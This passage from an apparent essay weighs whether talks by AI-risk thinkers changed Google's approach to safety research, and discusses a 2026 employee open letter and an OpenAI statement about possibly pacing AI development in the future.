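Whether Google changed course depends on what one wanted it to do. Soares dates the proper start of the company's alignment research to 2016, two years after Bostrom and Hofstadter visited. Tegmark, who was asking for more safety research in 2017, could count that as progress, although nothing connects it to any of the talks. Google kept building more capable AI throughout, so someone who thinks the only adequate response is to stop would conclude that a dozen years of invited talks achieved nothing.

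The same argument has already started over the 2026 letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reprints a statement in which OpenAI says that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that the company hopes to help develop the means to do so. Optimists can read this as employees' worries becoming company policy, while cynics can point out that the statement gives no date. The blogger thinks companies and governments have to prepare in advance, because by the time they agree that they need to slow down, it will be too late to start preparing.
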